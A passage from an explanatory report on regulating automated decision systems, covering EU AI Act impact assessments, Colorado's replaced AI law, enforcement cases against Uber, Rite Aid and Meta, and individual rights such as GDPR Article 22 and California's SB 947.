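The deployer notifies the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, and sends it a completed template. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment or reply, nor does it require the deployer to publish the full document. Public authorities must enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, where entries on law enforcement, migration and border control are not open to the public. A private bank has no such duty, so its customers may never see any part of its assessment.

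Many deployers will also need a *data protection impact assessment* under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. An organisation must carry one out before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people. The organisation describes what it will do with the data, whether that is necessary and proportionate, what the risks are and how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts, a safeguard that Article 27 lacks. It has to ask for the views of affected people only "where appropriate", and Selbst criticises this condition for leaving the choice to the company.

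The benefits office would have to do both assessments. Much of their content would overlap, since both describe the same system and the people in its data. But the privacy assessment alone might miss the worst harm, because an office could protect claimants' data perfectly and still leave them without money for six weeks.

The Act originally said only that the fundamental rights assessment should complement the privacy assessment where the privacy assessment already met some of the requirements. Since 27 July 2026, a deployer can refer to the relevant sections of its privacy assessment or copy them into the fundamental rights assessment. The EU's AI Office must also provide a template that allows this, possibly with an automated tool. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines with such a template when it proposed the amendments in November 2025.

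Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the change as "greater allowances" for deployers. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from the campaign network EDRi, says that the whole package of amendments "should never have been put forward" and that it weakened the Act. That seems too strong for Article 27 itself, because the article still requires all the same contents and copying a description of the data does little harm. The delay harms affected people more, since deployers can now use high-risk systems for longer before they have to assess them.

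### How Colorado adopted and repealed a duty to assess

In 2024, Colorado passed the first US state law to regulate AI across many kinds of important decisions, including those about jobs, housing and health care. The law would have required deployers, including private companies, to assess their systems every year. It also would have required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

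These duties reinforced each other. A company would have learned about a risk from its assessment, and if it then ignored the risk, it would have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care. That could have given Colorado's assessments the legal force that the Supreme Court took away from environmental assessments.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with "reservations", and attempts to rewrite it failed in the regular legislative session of 2025 and again in a special session, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the original law. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that parts of the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case.

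The suit focused on the requirements about algorithmic discrimination, so the dispute is related to the one over the four-fifths rule. Supporters of the 2024 law worried that companies would not look for discrimination unless somebody made them.

Senators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Davis Polk, lists the assessments, the risk-management programmes and the duty of reasonable care among the "most controversial elements" that the new act omits. No company had yet had to comply with any of them. EPIC noted that the repeal might leave xAI with little or nothing to sue over.

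The replacement relies on notice, correction and human review, which the 2024 law had also included in some form. From 1 January 2027, deployers must tell people when they use a covered tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain in plain language, within 30 days, what part the tool played. The person can ask to see and correct the personal data it used, and can request a meaningful human review. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that the right to correct data covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores.

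Developers must give deployers technical documentation, including a tool's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. Both must keep records of their compliance for at least three years. The act creates no new right to sue, but it sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases under existing law. This could help when an employer and a software company blame each other.

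The attorney general enforces the act. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the office must give the company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix it before taking action.

The new rights help some people more than an assessment would have. An applicant rejected because of a wrong date on file can have the date corrected and a person review the decision, whereas an annual report would not have helped. But these rights depend on individuals noticing bad decisions in their own cases. Suppose a tool marks down everyone over fifty and rejects 9,500 applicants. Each rejected applicant can receive an accurate explanation of their own case without any of them seeing the pattern. The new law lacks the 2024 law's requirement that the employer look for such patterns.

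The act leaves important details to the attorney general's rules. The attorney general must make rules on explanations after adverse decisions and on people's rights, and may make others, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a first draft on 11 August, covering what to tell a rejected applicant, who is qualified to conduct a human review and which records to keep. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the draft also offered two competing tests for whether the law covers a tool, and that the choice between them would determine whether it covers some of the most common recruiting software.

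Colorado's act covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, which is broader than New York's rule. An employer that weighs a score equally with two other factors needs no audit in New York but would probably have to notify applicants in Colorado.

A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the attorney general's office held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties, and for an estimate of compliance costs. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind the office and that its terms were undefined. Law360's *Colo. AI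 Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups. EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

The business groups are right that companies cannot prepare properly for rules they have not seen. As of early December, less than a month before the act takes effect, the attorney general's office appears not to have published final rules. Davis Polk describes the effective date as conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time.

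### Paperwork and the people who can use it

Selbst gives strong reasons to expect that many of the assessments would have lacked substance anyway, in which case Colorado's repeal would matter less. The people who know enough to assess a system mostly work for the company that builds it, and they interpret legal duties to fit the company's existing priorities, which scholars call *legal managerialism*.

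Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into how American employers responded to discrimination law. The law was vague, so employers decided for themselves what compliance meant. They created personnel offices, appointed diversity officers and ran training courses. These measures often did little about discrimination, but judges began to accept them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Companies could respond in the same way to a law requiring impact assessments, because it has to be vague enough to cover many kinds of system. A company could fill in every section of an assessment without ever changing a product, and later show it to a court as evidence of compliance.

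Practitioners report similar problems with assessments of the social effects of large projects, such as mines and dams. They say companies tend to produce documents that only just satisfy the regulator, partly because regulators have few resources to check them. The public often gets only a chance to comment. Residents may lack the technical and legal knowledge to use it, and they tire of being consulted when little changes.

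But company priorities do not always defeat a law's purpose. Selbst cites research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who found that companies took privacy more seriously once they treated it as an ordinary business risk. Regulators can also use the burden of an assessment as an incentive. Under the environmental act, a project that follows accepted practices often needs only a much shorter study. A law on algorithms could similarly offer a short form to developers who use methods that regulators have already judged adequate, which would reward them for changing the product as well as for documenting it well.

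Impact assessments are meant to make developers think about harm early and to produce a record of what they decided and why. Selbst expects them to achieve the first aim only in organisations that feel a social obligation. Selbst's main defence of assessments is the record, which Selbst thinks can justify the requirement whatever a company's motives. Lawmakers who regulate without this information would be "operating partly in the dark".

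Even a self-serving assessment can be useful, because it commits the organisation to specific statements. Suppose a benefits office writes that about 1,000 people with correct claims will face an investigation each year, and its files later show 3,000. A claimant's lawyer can ask when the office found out and why it did not update the forecast. If the office had written nothing, it could say that nobody could have foreseen the problem. A duty to assess makes that excuse harder to use.

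The argument works only if the statements are specific and outsiders can read them. "The office will monitor for bias" commits nobody to anything, so a form should require numbers, dates and the name of the person responsible. Access varies widely. Canada's departments have to publish their results, so a claimant there could look up the forecast. Article 27 would give the regulator the completed template but a claimant only a summary. Colorado's 2024 law would have let the attorney general demand an assessment but kept it from the public. The law that replaced it does not require a forecast.

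## Regulators and equality bodies

Auditors and assessors can usually only report a problem, but a regulator can often make a company fix it. Some regulators can demand records, impose fines, inspect a company's offices, ban a use or make the company delete a model. An *equality body*, a public institution that handles discrimination complaints, often has weaker powers and may be unable to enforce its own rulings.

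### Demanding records and ordering changes

In November 2019, a software developer complained online that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Outsiders could not tell whether the card discriminated against women, because its issuer, Goldman Sachs, held the records. The New York State Department of Financial Services obtained the records and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. It also read thousands of pages of documents and interviewed witnesses.

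The department's 2021 report found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised Goldman Sachs for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. Spouses who share their finances can still have different credit histories, and the department had the data to account for this. If the bank had hired its own auditor and published the same conclusion, the public would have had less reason to believe it.

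The Italian data protection authority used its powers to require changes that an auditor could only have recommended. It inspected Foodinho, a food-delivery company owned by Glovo, whose software rated riders and used the ratings to allocate work. In 2021 it fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered the company to check the accuracy of its data, give riders a way to contest automated decisions and prevent customers' ratings from producing discriminatory results.

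A company that refuses to explain a decision often claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must submit this claim to the data protection authority or a court, which decides whether the secrecy is justified (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The applicant may still not see all the information.

### The fine against Uber

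In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the authority's summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had let software block drivers' accounts in Europe between 2018 and 2022 without any human involvement. Drivers cannot earn money through the app while their accounts are blocked.

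As Rijo explains, the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company can make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

The case began in 2020, when the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023, for not telling drivers enough about their data, and €290 million in 2024, for sending data outside the EU.

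Uber's software suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as apparent detours to raise the fare. According to the Dutch regulator, the software also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent decisions and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It calls the $966 million fine disproportionate, partly because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

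That figure covers one year and one reason for removal, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended over suspected fraud. But Uber is right that the size of the fine is a poor measure of how much drivers lost. The authority calculated it as a fraction of the company's 2025 turnover. This makes sense because a fine based on a few hundred drivers' lost fares would not deter a company of Uber's size.

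The fine also came six years after the complaint, when Uber had already stopped the practice. Uber has appealed, and large European fines are often reduced or overturned after years in court. Three earlier Dutch fines against the company were also unresolved in August 2026, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Any money Uber pays will go to the state, so drivers who want compensation will have to bring a separate case.

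### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further in 2023 and barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. When the software reported a match, employees might follow the customer, search them or call the police.

The FTC's complaint described thousands of false matches. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black or Asian neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, and it often loaded poor-quality pictures from security cameras and employees' phones.

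The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the photographs it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and to tell other companies that had received the material to do the same. Lawyers call the forced deletion of models and algorithms *algorithmic disgorgement*. If a company only had to delete the photographs, it could keep a model that retained much of their value.

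The FTC had already ordered other companies to delete models. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. Deletion can hurt a developer more than a fine if its main asset is a model. Rite Aid probably lost less, since it had stopped using the technology three years before the FTC's order. The chain was in bankruptcy at the time of the order and paid no fine. It closed its last stores in 2025, so the five-year ban was barely tested.

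The FTC based the case on a general ban on unfair business practices. It had to prove only that Rite Aid had exposed customers to substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed, not that the company had broken a discrimination law. An agency that no longer pursues unequal effects as discrimination can still use this approach, but only if it is willing to.

### Facebook's job advertisements

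An employer advertising on Facebook can restrict the audience, which is called *targeting*. Facebook's algorithm then chooses who in that audience sees the advertisement, which is called *delivery*. In 2016, ProPublica revealed that advertisers could exclude people by sex or race, even when advertising jobs and homes. Facebook took two and a half years to remove the option, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). The US housing department then sued, alleging that the delivery algorithm still excluded people when the advertiser had not asked it to.

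The campaign group Global Witness tested how Facebook delivers job advertisements by paying it to advertise real vacancies. The group used neutral words and pictures, allowed Facebook to show the advertisements to adults of any gender, and set the campaign to maximise clicks. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* reports that the advertisements ran for two days at a time in France and the Netherlands. Because Global Witness had set no gender preference, any large difference between the numbers of men and women shown an advertisement had to come from Facebook's delivery.

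| Country | Job advertised | Who saw the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| UK | Pilot | 75% men |
| UK | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |
| France | Preschool teacher | 93% women |
| France | Mechanic | 6% women |

Arab News reported the UK figures, which come from an earlier round of tests, and Ekklesia reported the Dutch figures. The French figures appear in Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026). Across the six countries Global Witness tested, men made up 90.9% of the people who saw advertisements for mechanics, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw advertisements for preschool teachers.

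These gaps are very large by the standards of hiring audits. If half of the French audience were women, a woman would have been about one-sixteenth as likely as a man to see the mechanic's job (6 divided by 94), an impact ratio of 0.06. However, Global Witness chose jobs with strong stereotypes, so the results do not show how Facebook delivers a typical job advertisement. They also do not show what caused the gaps. The algorithm learns from what people click, and may have been repeating past differences between men's and women's clicks.

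In both France and the Netherlands, the campaigners complained to the equality body and the data protection authority. Global Witness brought the Dutch complaints with Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation. Its lawyer, Berty Bannor, told Anadolu Ajansı that Facebook's owner, Meta, had admitted at the hearing that the algorithm used data such as age, interests, location and gender (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). Meta also argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

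On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. The ruling depended on the burden of proof. As the complainants' lawyers explain in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, the Institute accepted that Global Witness's tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to disprove and could not. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract any it found.

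This rule helps outsiders a great deal. Global Witness could not see inside the algorithm, but it did not have to explain how the algorithm worked. The few advertisements it bought were enough to make Meta, which had all the data, justify the result. The Institute did not uphold every part of the complaint. The tests had also found differences by age, but the Institute made no finding of age discrimination.

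France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Meta had argued that its system simply finds the people most interested in an advertisement, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. The comparison is weak, because anyone can pick up a sports magazine, but a woman who wants to be a mechanic cannot find the advertisements that Facebook did not show her. The law also protects equal access to jobs in ways it does not protect equal access to offers on running shoes.

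The French body recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report its actions. A Meta spokesperson replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Neither body could fine Meta. The Dutch Institute's rulings are not legally binding, and the French decision was a recommendation.

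Meta had already stopped advertisers in the US from targeting job, housing and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode, and later extended this to Canada and the EU. But Global Witness found the gaps without using any targeting. In the US, a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department ended the housing dispute and required Meta to build a new system to reduce disparities in the delivery of housing advertisements. *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, published by MediaLaws, compares the Dutch case with that settlement.

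In October 2026, a year after the French decision, Bannor praised the Dutch ruling as a precedent but did not describe any change it had brought about in how Meta delivers job advertisements in Europe. In the United States, an agency that could take Meta to court reached a settlement that led to a fix. The European bodies had equally striking evidence but so far have mainly produced rulings that other complainants can cite.

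### How the EU AI Act will enforce its duties

The EU AI Act should give authorities more rules to enforce and more records to inspect. Its high-risk category includes systems used to target job advertisements, filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers of these systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias and keep detailed technical documentation.

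Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must show that it meets these requirements, a process called *conformity assessment*. Who checks this depends on the type of system.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, credit, education or welfare | The developer |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, that fully follow official standards | The developer or an outside body, as the developer chooses |
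| Biometric systems that do not fully follow such standards | An outside body |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | An outside body if the law on that product requires one |

A *notified body* is an outside body approved by a government. Most hiring tools will never be assessed by one, since their developers will do the assessment themselves. A developer can also declare that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk because it performs only a minor task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants should not qualify.

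Outside scrutiny of these tools will therefore come mostly after launch, from each country's market surveillance authority. The authority can examine a system's documentation and the data used to train and test it, and can demand the source code if these are not enough to establish whether the system complies. It can also order the developer to correct or withdraw the system. Fines for breaking the main duties for high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

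Article 77 of the EU AI Act lets equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation the Act requires if they need it for their work. If the documentation doesn't show whether discrimination has taken place, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

Suppose a rejected applicant aged 58 complains to an equality body about a hiring tool. Under ordinary discrimination law, the body might have to wait for an organisation like Global Witness to supply figures. The Act would let it read the developer's test results by age. If the developer had tested only for sex and race, the body could ask for a test of whether applicants over 50 score lower. This could be a major improvement, provided the authority has staff who can run the test. A deployer's Article 27 assessment would be another source of evidence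 where the Act requires one.

### The delay and the missing standards

None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. The Act originally set a deadline of August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The 2026 amendments moved these deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

One reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets goals, such as examining data for bias, and leaves European standards bodies to work out how companies can meet them. In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline since updated. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still unfinished.

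The European Parliament approved the delay in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), presented the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. That concern is fair, because a company that designed its bias tests in 2025 could have found a year later that the official standard required different ones.

The delay also allows more systems to qualify for an exemption. The Act generally does not cover high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline unless their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the Act's main duties for years by not changing the design significantly.

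The draft standard prEN 18283, which opened for public comment in October 2026, may settle what counts as adequate bias testing. Such standards are voluntary, but once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that systems that follow it meet the corresponding legal requirement, so most developers will probably use it.

According to Napolitano's summary, the draft requires a developer to identify the groups at risk, starting from the traits in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, race, disability and age. Before testing, the developer must choose a metric for each risk, justify the choice and decide how large an error to tolerate. It must record this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The draft also states that a system cannot satisfy every metric at once.

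Fixing the tolerance in advance would prevent some of the abuses described earlier, such as trying different metrics until one gives a good result, but developers would still choose the metric. The benefits tool's flags, for example, were equally precise for both groups, but the tool put people with correct claims in one group under investigation four times as often as those in the other. If the developer listed unreliable flags as the main risk, it could choose precision as the metric and the tool would pass. If it listed false accusations instead, it would need to use the false positive rate, and the tool would fail unless the developer had set a very generous tolerance.

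The draft requires tests of the data and of the system's output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. This would be a serious omission in a case like the Dutch student grants, where most of the disparity arose when staff chose whom to visit. Only the developer and the authorities would see the bias profile, so a rejected applicant could not find out which kind of unfairness the developer had decided to tolerate. A public summary of the chosen metrics and limits would reveal few trade secrets and let outsiders object to a bad choice.

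### The American reversal

The US has no equivalent of the AI Act, so federal agencies have relied on older laws. On 4 April 2024, several of them declared that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to any other practice, in a *Joint Statement* on enforcing civil rights, competition and consumer law (US Department of Justice, 2024).

The statement gave practical examples. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders that a model's complexity was no excuse for breaking the law and that they had to give rejected borrowers accurate and specific reasons. The Justice Department had argued in court that housing discrimination law covers tenant-screening software. The EEOC, which handles job discrimination, had explained how a hiring algorithm could break the law through its unequal effects alone.

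A year later, the new president, Donald Trump, rejected that last idea. His Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, set a policy of eliminating liability for disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give enforcement of this liability low priority, review their pending cases and identify rules to repeal. He also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose the same liability.

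The EEOC then gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close complaints that rested only on unequal effects. In December, the Justice Department repealed its rules against unjustified racial disparities in programmes that receive its funding. Its 2026 opinion against the hiring guidelines extended this policy. The agencies can still pursue intentional discrimination, but few people can prove that an employer meant to discriminate by buying a tool it did not understand. Liability for effects therefore matters a great deal for machine learning.

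In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over its lending models. According to the attorney general, one model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The settlement required Earnest to test its models for unfair results and report to the attorney general. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that also cover automated tools.

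Since January 2026, an Illinois law has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Under a Texas law that took effect the same day, unequal effects alone do not prove an intent to discriminate. In January 2027, California's privacy regulator will begin imposing duties on companies that use automated decision-making, and Colorado's law on notice and human review will take effect. An applicant's protection now depends heavily on the state, and a national employer has to follow several sets of rules for the same tool. The federal reversal has therefore removed much less of the legal burden on companies than its supporters might have hoped.

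### Gaps between British regulators

The UK divides oversight of machine learning systems among existing regulators. When Global Witness complained about Facebook's job advertisements there, it had to approach the Equality and Human Rights Commission about discrimination and the ICO about personal data. The same algorithm had produced both problems, but neither regulator was responsible for the whole case.

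The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. Its inquiry began in July 2025 and drew on more than 70 written submissions. The committee found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but nobody coordinates them, so people are left without redress when a harm falls outside every regulator's remit. Its examples included software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and tools that flag workers for disciplinary action without good cause.

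The committee also objected that large developers have too much freedom to pass their liability on to deployers. A small employer that buys a hiring tool may have to answer for the tool's bias, even though only the developer could have detected or fixed it. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. For a biased model that would normally be the developer, but an employer should still answer for its own choices, such as where it sets the cut-off.

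It recommended an AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions for abuses. A coordinator could at least decide who handles a complaint and share technical staff among agencies that cannot each afford their own. But a new body would need years to build expertise and could add another overlapping set of rules. Meanwhile, the UK has loosened one of its existing rules. Since February 2026, companies there can make most important decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

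### Cost, capacity and changes of government

Companies often say they would accept clear rules but cannot plan for vague ones. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly delayed the problem without fixing it. A developer has to pay for documentation, testing and legal advice before it earns anything from a system. A large company can spread these costs over more sales than a small one can, so heavy rules may protect the companies that regulators worry about most.

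The argument about uncertainty is strong for the AI Act, whose standards do not exist yet, but weaker for Uber, which faced older rules. France restricted automated judgements about people in 1978, the EU adopted a general rule in 1995, and the GDPR had applied since May 2018. Even old rules can change in court, however, and companies that sell credit scores had reason to be surprised by a 2023 ruling. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

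Regulators struggle to afford enough statisticians and engineers to look for violations before anyone complains, because technology companies can pay far more. The department enforcing New York's hiring law relied mainly on complaints and found few violations. Agencies can share or borrow experts. In the student grant audit, for example, the Dutch statistics office supplied the figures on origin. This is much cheaper than giving every regulator its own laboratory, but someone still has to decide which systems to examine more closely.

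Political support is harder to arrange. In December 2025, the FTC cited the administration's AI policy when it withdrew an order it had imposed a year earlier on the AI writing company Rytr. European regulators also face pressure from abroad. Sterling quotes a US State Department official who called fines on American technology companies the "biggest single source of friction" in economic relations with the EU.

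Binding power is still worth having, because the bodies that had it got the strongest results in these cases. Massachusetts made a lender test its models and the FTC made Rite Aid delete its models, whereas the equality bodies had to rely on Meta's cooperation. But officials can decide not to use this power. After the EEOC closes an American job applicant's complaint about unequal effects, the applicant can still go to court, but has to find the evidence and the money without the agency's help.

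## How affected people and communities challenge systems

To challenge an automated decision without an agency's help, a person has to learn that software played a part, get an explanation, correct any wrong data, persuade someone to review the decision and, if all that fails, go to court. Few people get that far. If 1,000 people had good grounds to complain and half of those remaining got through each of these five steps, about 31 would reach court.

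### Where individual challenges fail

Many people never challenge a system because nobody tells them about it. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often do not know when AI affects them and their rights. HR Dive (2026) reports that job applicants are suing Eightfold AI in California, alleging that it compiled reports on them without their knowledge and ranked them by "likelihood of success". If the allegation is true, an applicant could have been rejected because of an error in a report they did not know existed.

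Explanations of automated decisions are often too general to help people challenge them. An applicant who is told that "other candidates matched the role more closely" still needs to know which facts lowered their score, even if the explanation is true. Correcting data helps only if the data are wrong, and a score based on accurate data can still be unfair because of something it leaves out. Colorado's new right to correction, for example, covers facts but not scores.

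A human review may change nothing if the reviewer has only two minutes and sees the same score. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to close several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Those drivers had a union's support, but a person acting alone would usually have to spend far more on a lawsuit than they lost because of the decision.

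### Article 22 and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR contains the restriction on solely automated decisions that led to Uber's 2026 fine. Rijo notes that the regulation gives two examples of effects serious enough for the restriction to apply: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2017 that human involvement had to be meaningful, "not a token review". They also read the article as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. This matters because people cannot object to a decision they don't know about. The European Commission has since tried to change that reading.

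The word "solely" leaves companies an obvious loophole. Suppose a tool scores 10,000 applicants and a recruiter opens each rejected file for five seconds. This takes at most about 14 hours, and the company can then say that a person made every decision. The company's logs would show how long the recruiter spent on each file and how often they overruled the score, but the applicant does not have the logs.

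The closest the GDPR comes to stating a right to an explanation is Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Article 22, which covers those decisions, does not spell out such a right. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that Article 15 required only a general description of the system, and that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision.

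The EU's Court of Justice took a more generous view in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the person was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be acceptable to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, for example that two more years at the same address would have brought them above the cut-off.

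In May 2025 an Austrian court applied this ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. Rijo adds that most people discover an automated decision by requesting access to their data. But someone has to be suspicious enough to make the request, and the answer, like the explanations Colorado will require, covers only their own case.

### California's law on automated dismissal

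California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, protects people who already have a job. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026), after vetoing a different version the year before. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027.

Under the act, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, say that no other US state has such a ban. An employer that relies primarily on a system must have a person corroborate the output and must notify the employee when announcing the decision. If the employee asks, the employer must also describe which of the employee's data the system used. The act also forbids employers from using a system to predict and punish workers' use of their legal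 rights.

The legislature weakened the bill considerably before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier draft let workers sue for damages, gave them a copy of the past 12 months of the data used, and covered the "deactivation" of accounts as well as dismissal. The final act leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors and offers a description of the data instead of a copy. It also refers to employees where the drafts referred to workers, so it probably won't help delivery drivers who are legally self-employed.

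The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each case counted as one violation, an employer that dismissed 200 people without the required notice would owe $100,000, which a large company could easily afford. An employer could also argue that it owed no notice because the software was only one factor in the decision, much as employers in New York can avoid an audit by giving a score the same weight as other factors. Business groups, by contrast, complained that the definitions were too broad or too vague to follow.

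### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that other companies use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race. Workday replies that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

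One person's 100 rejections are weak evidence of discrimination by themselves. The plaintiffs cite testimony that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, someone who made 100 of them would have about a 0.04% chance of getting no offer at all. But chances vary widely between people and jobs. With so many people using the system, some would be rejected 100 times even if it were perfectly fair, so only a comparison between groups could show discrimination.

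Mobley first had to show that he could sue a software company. US laws on job discrimination cover employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday said it was none of these. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers, and dismissed the claim that it had discriminated on purpose. But she let Mobley proceed with the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, according to Midpage's summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024).

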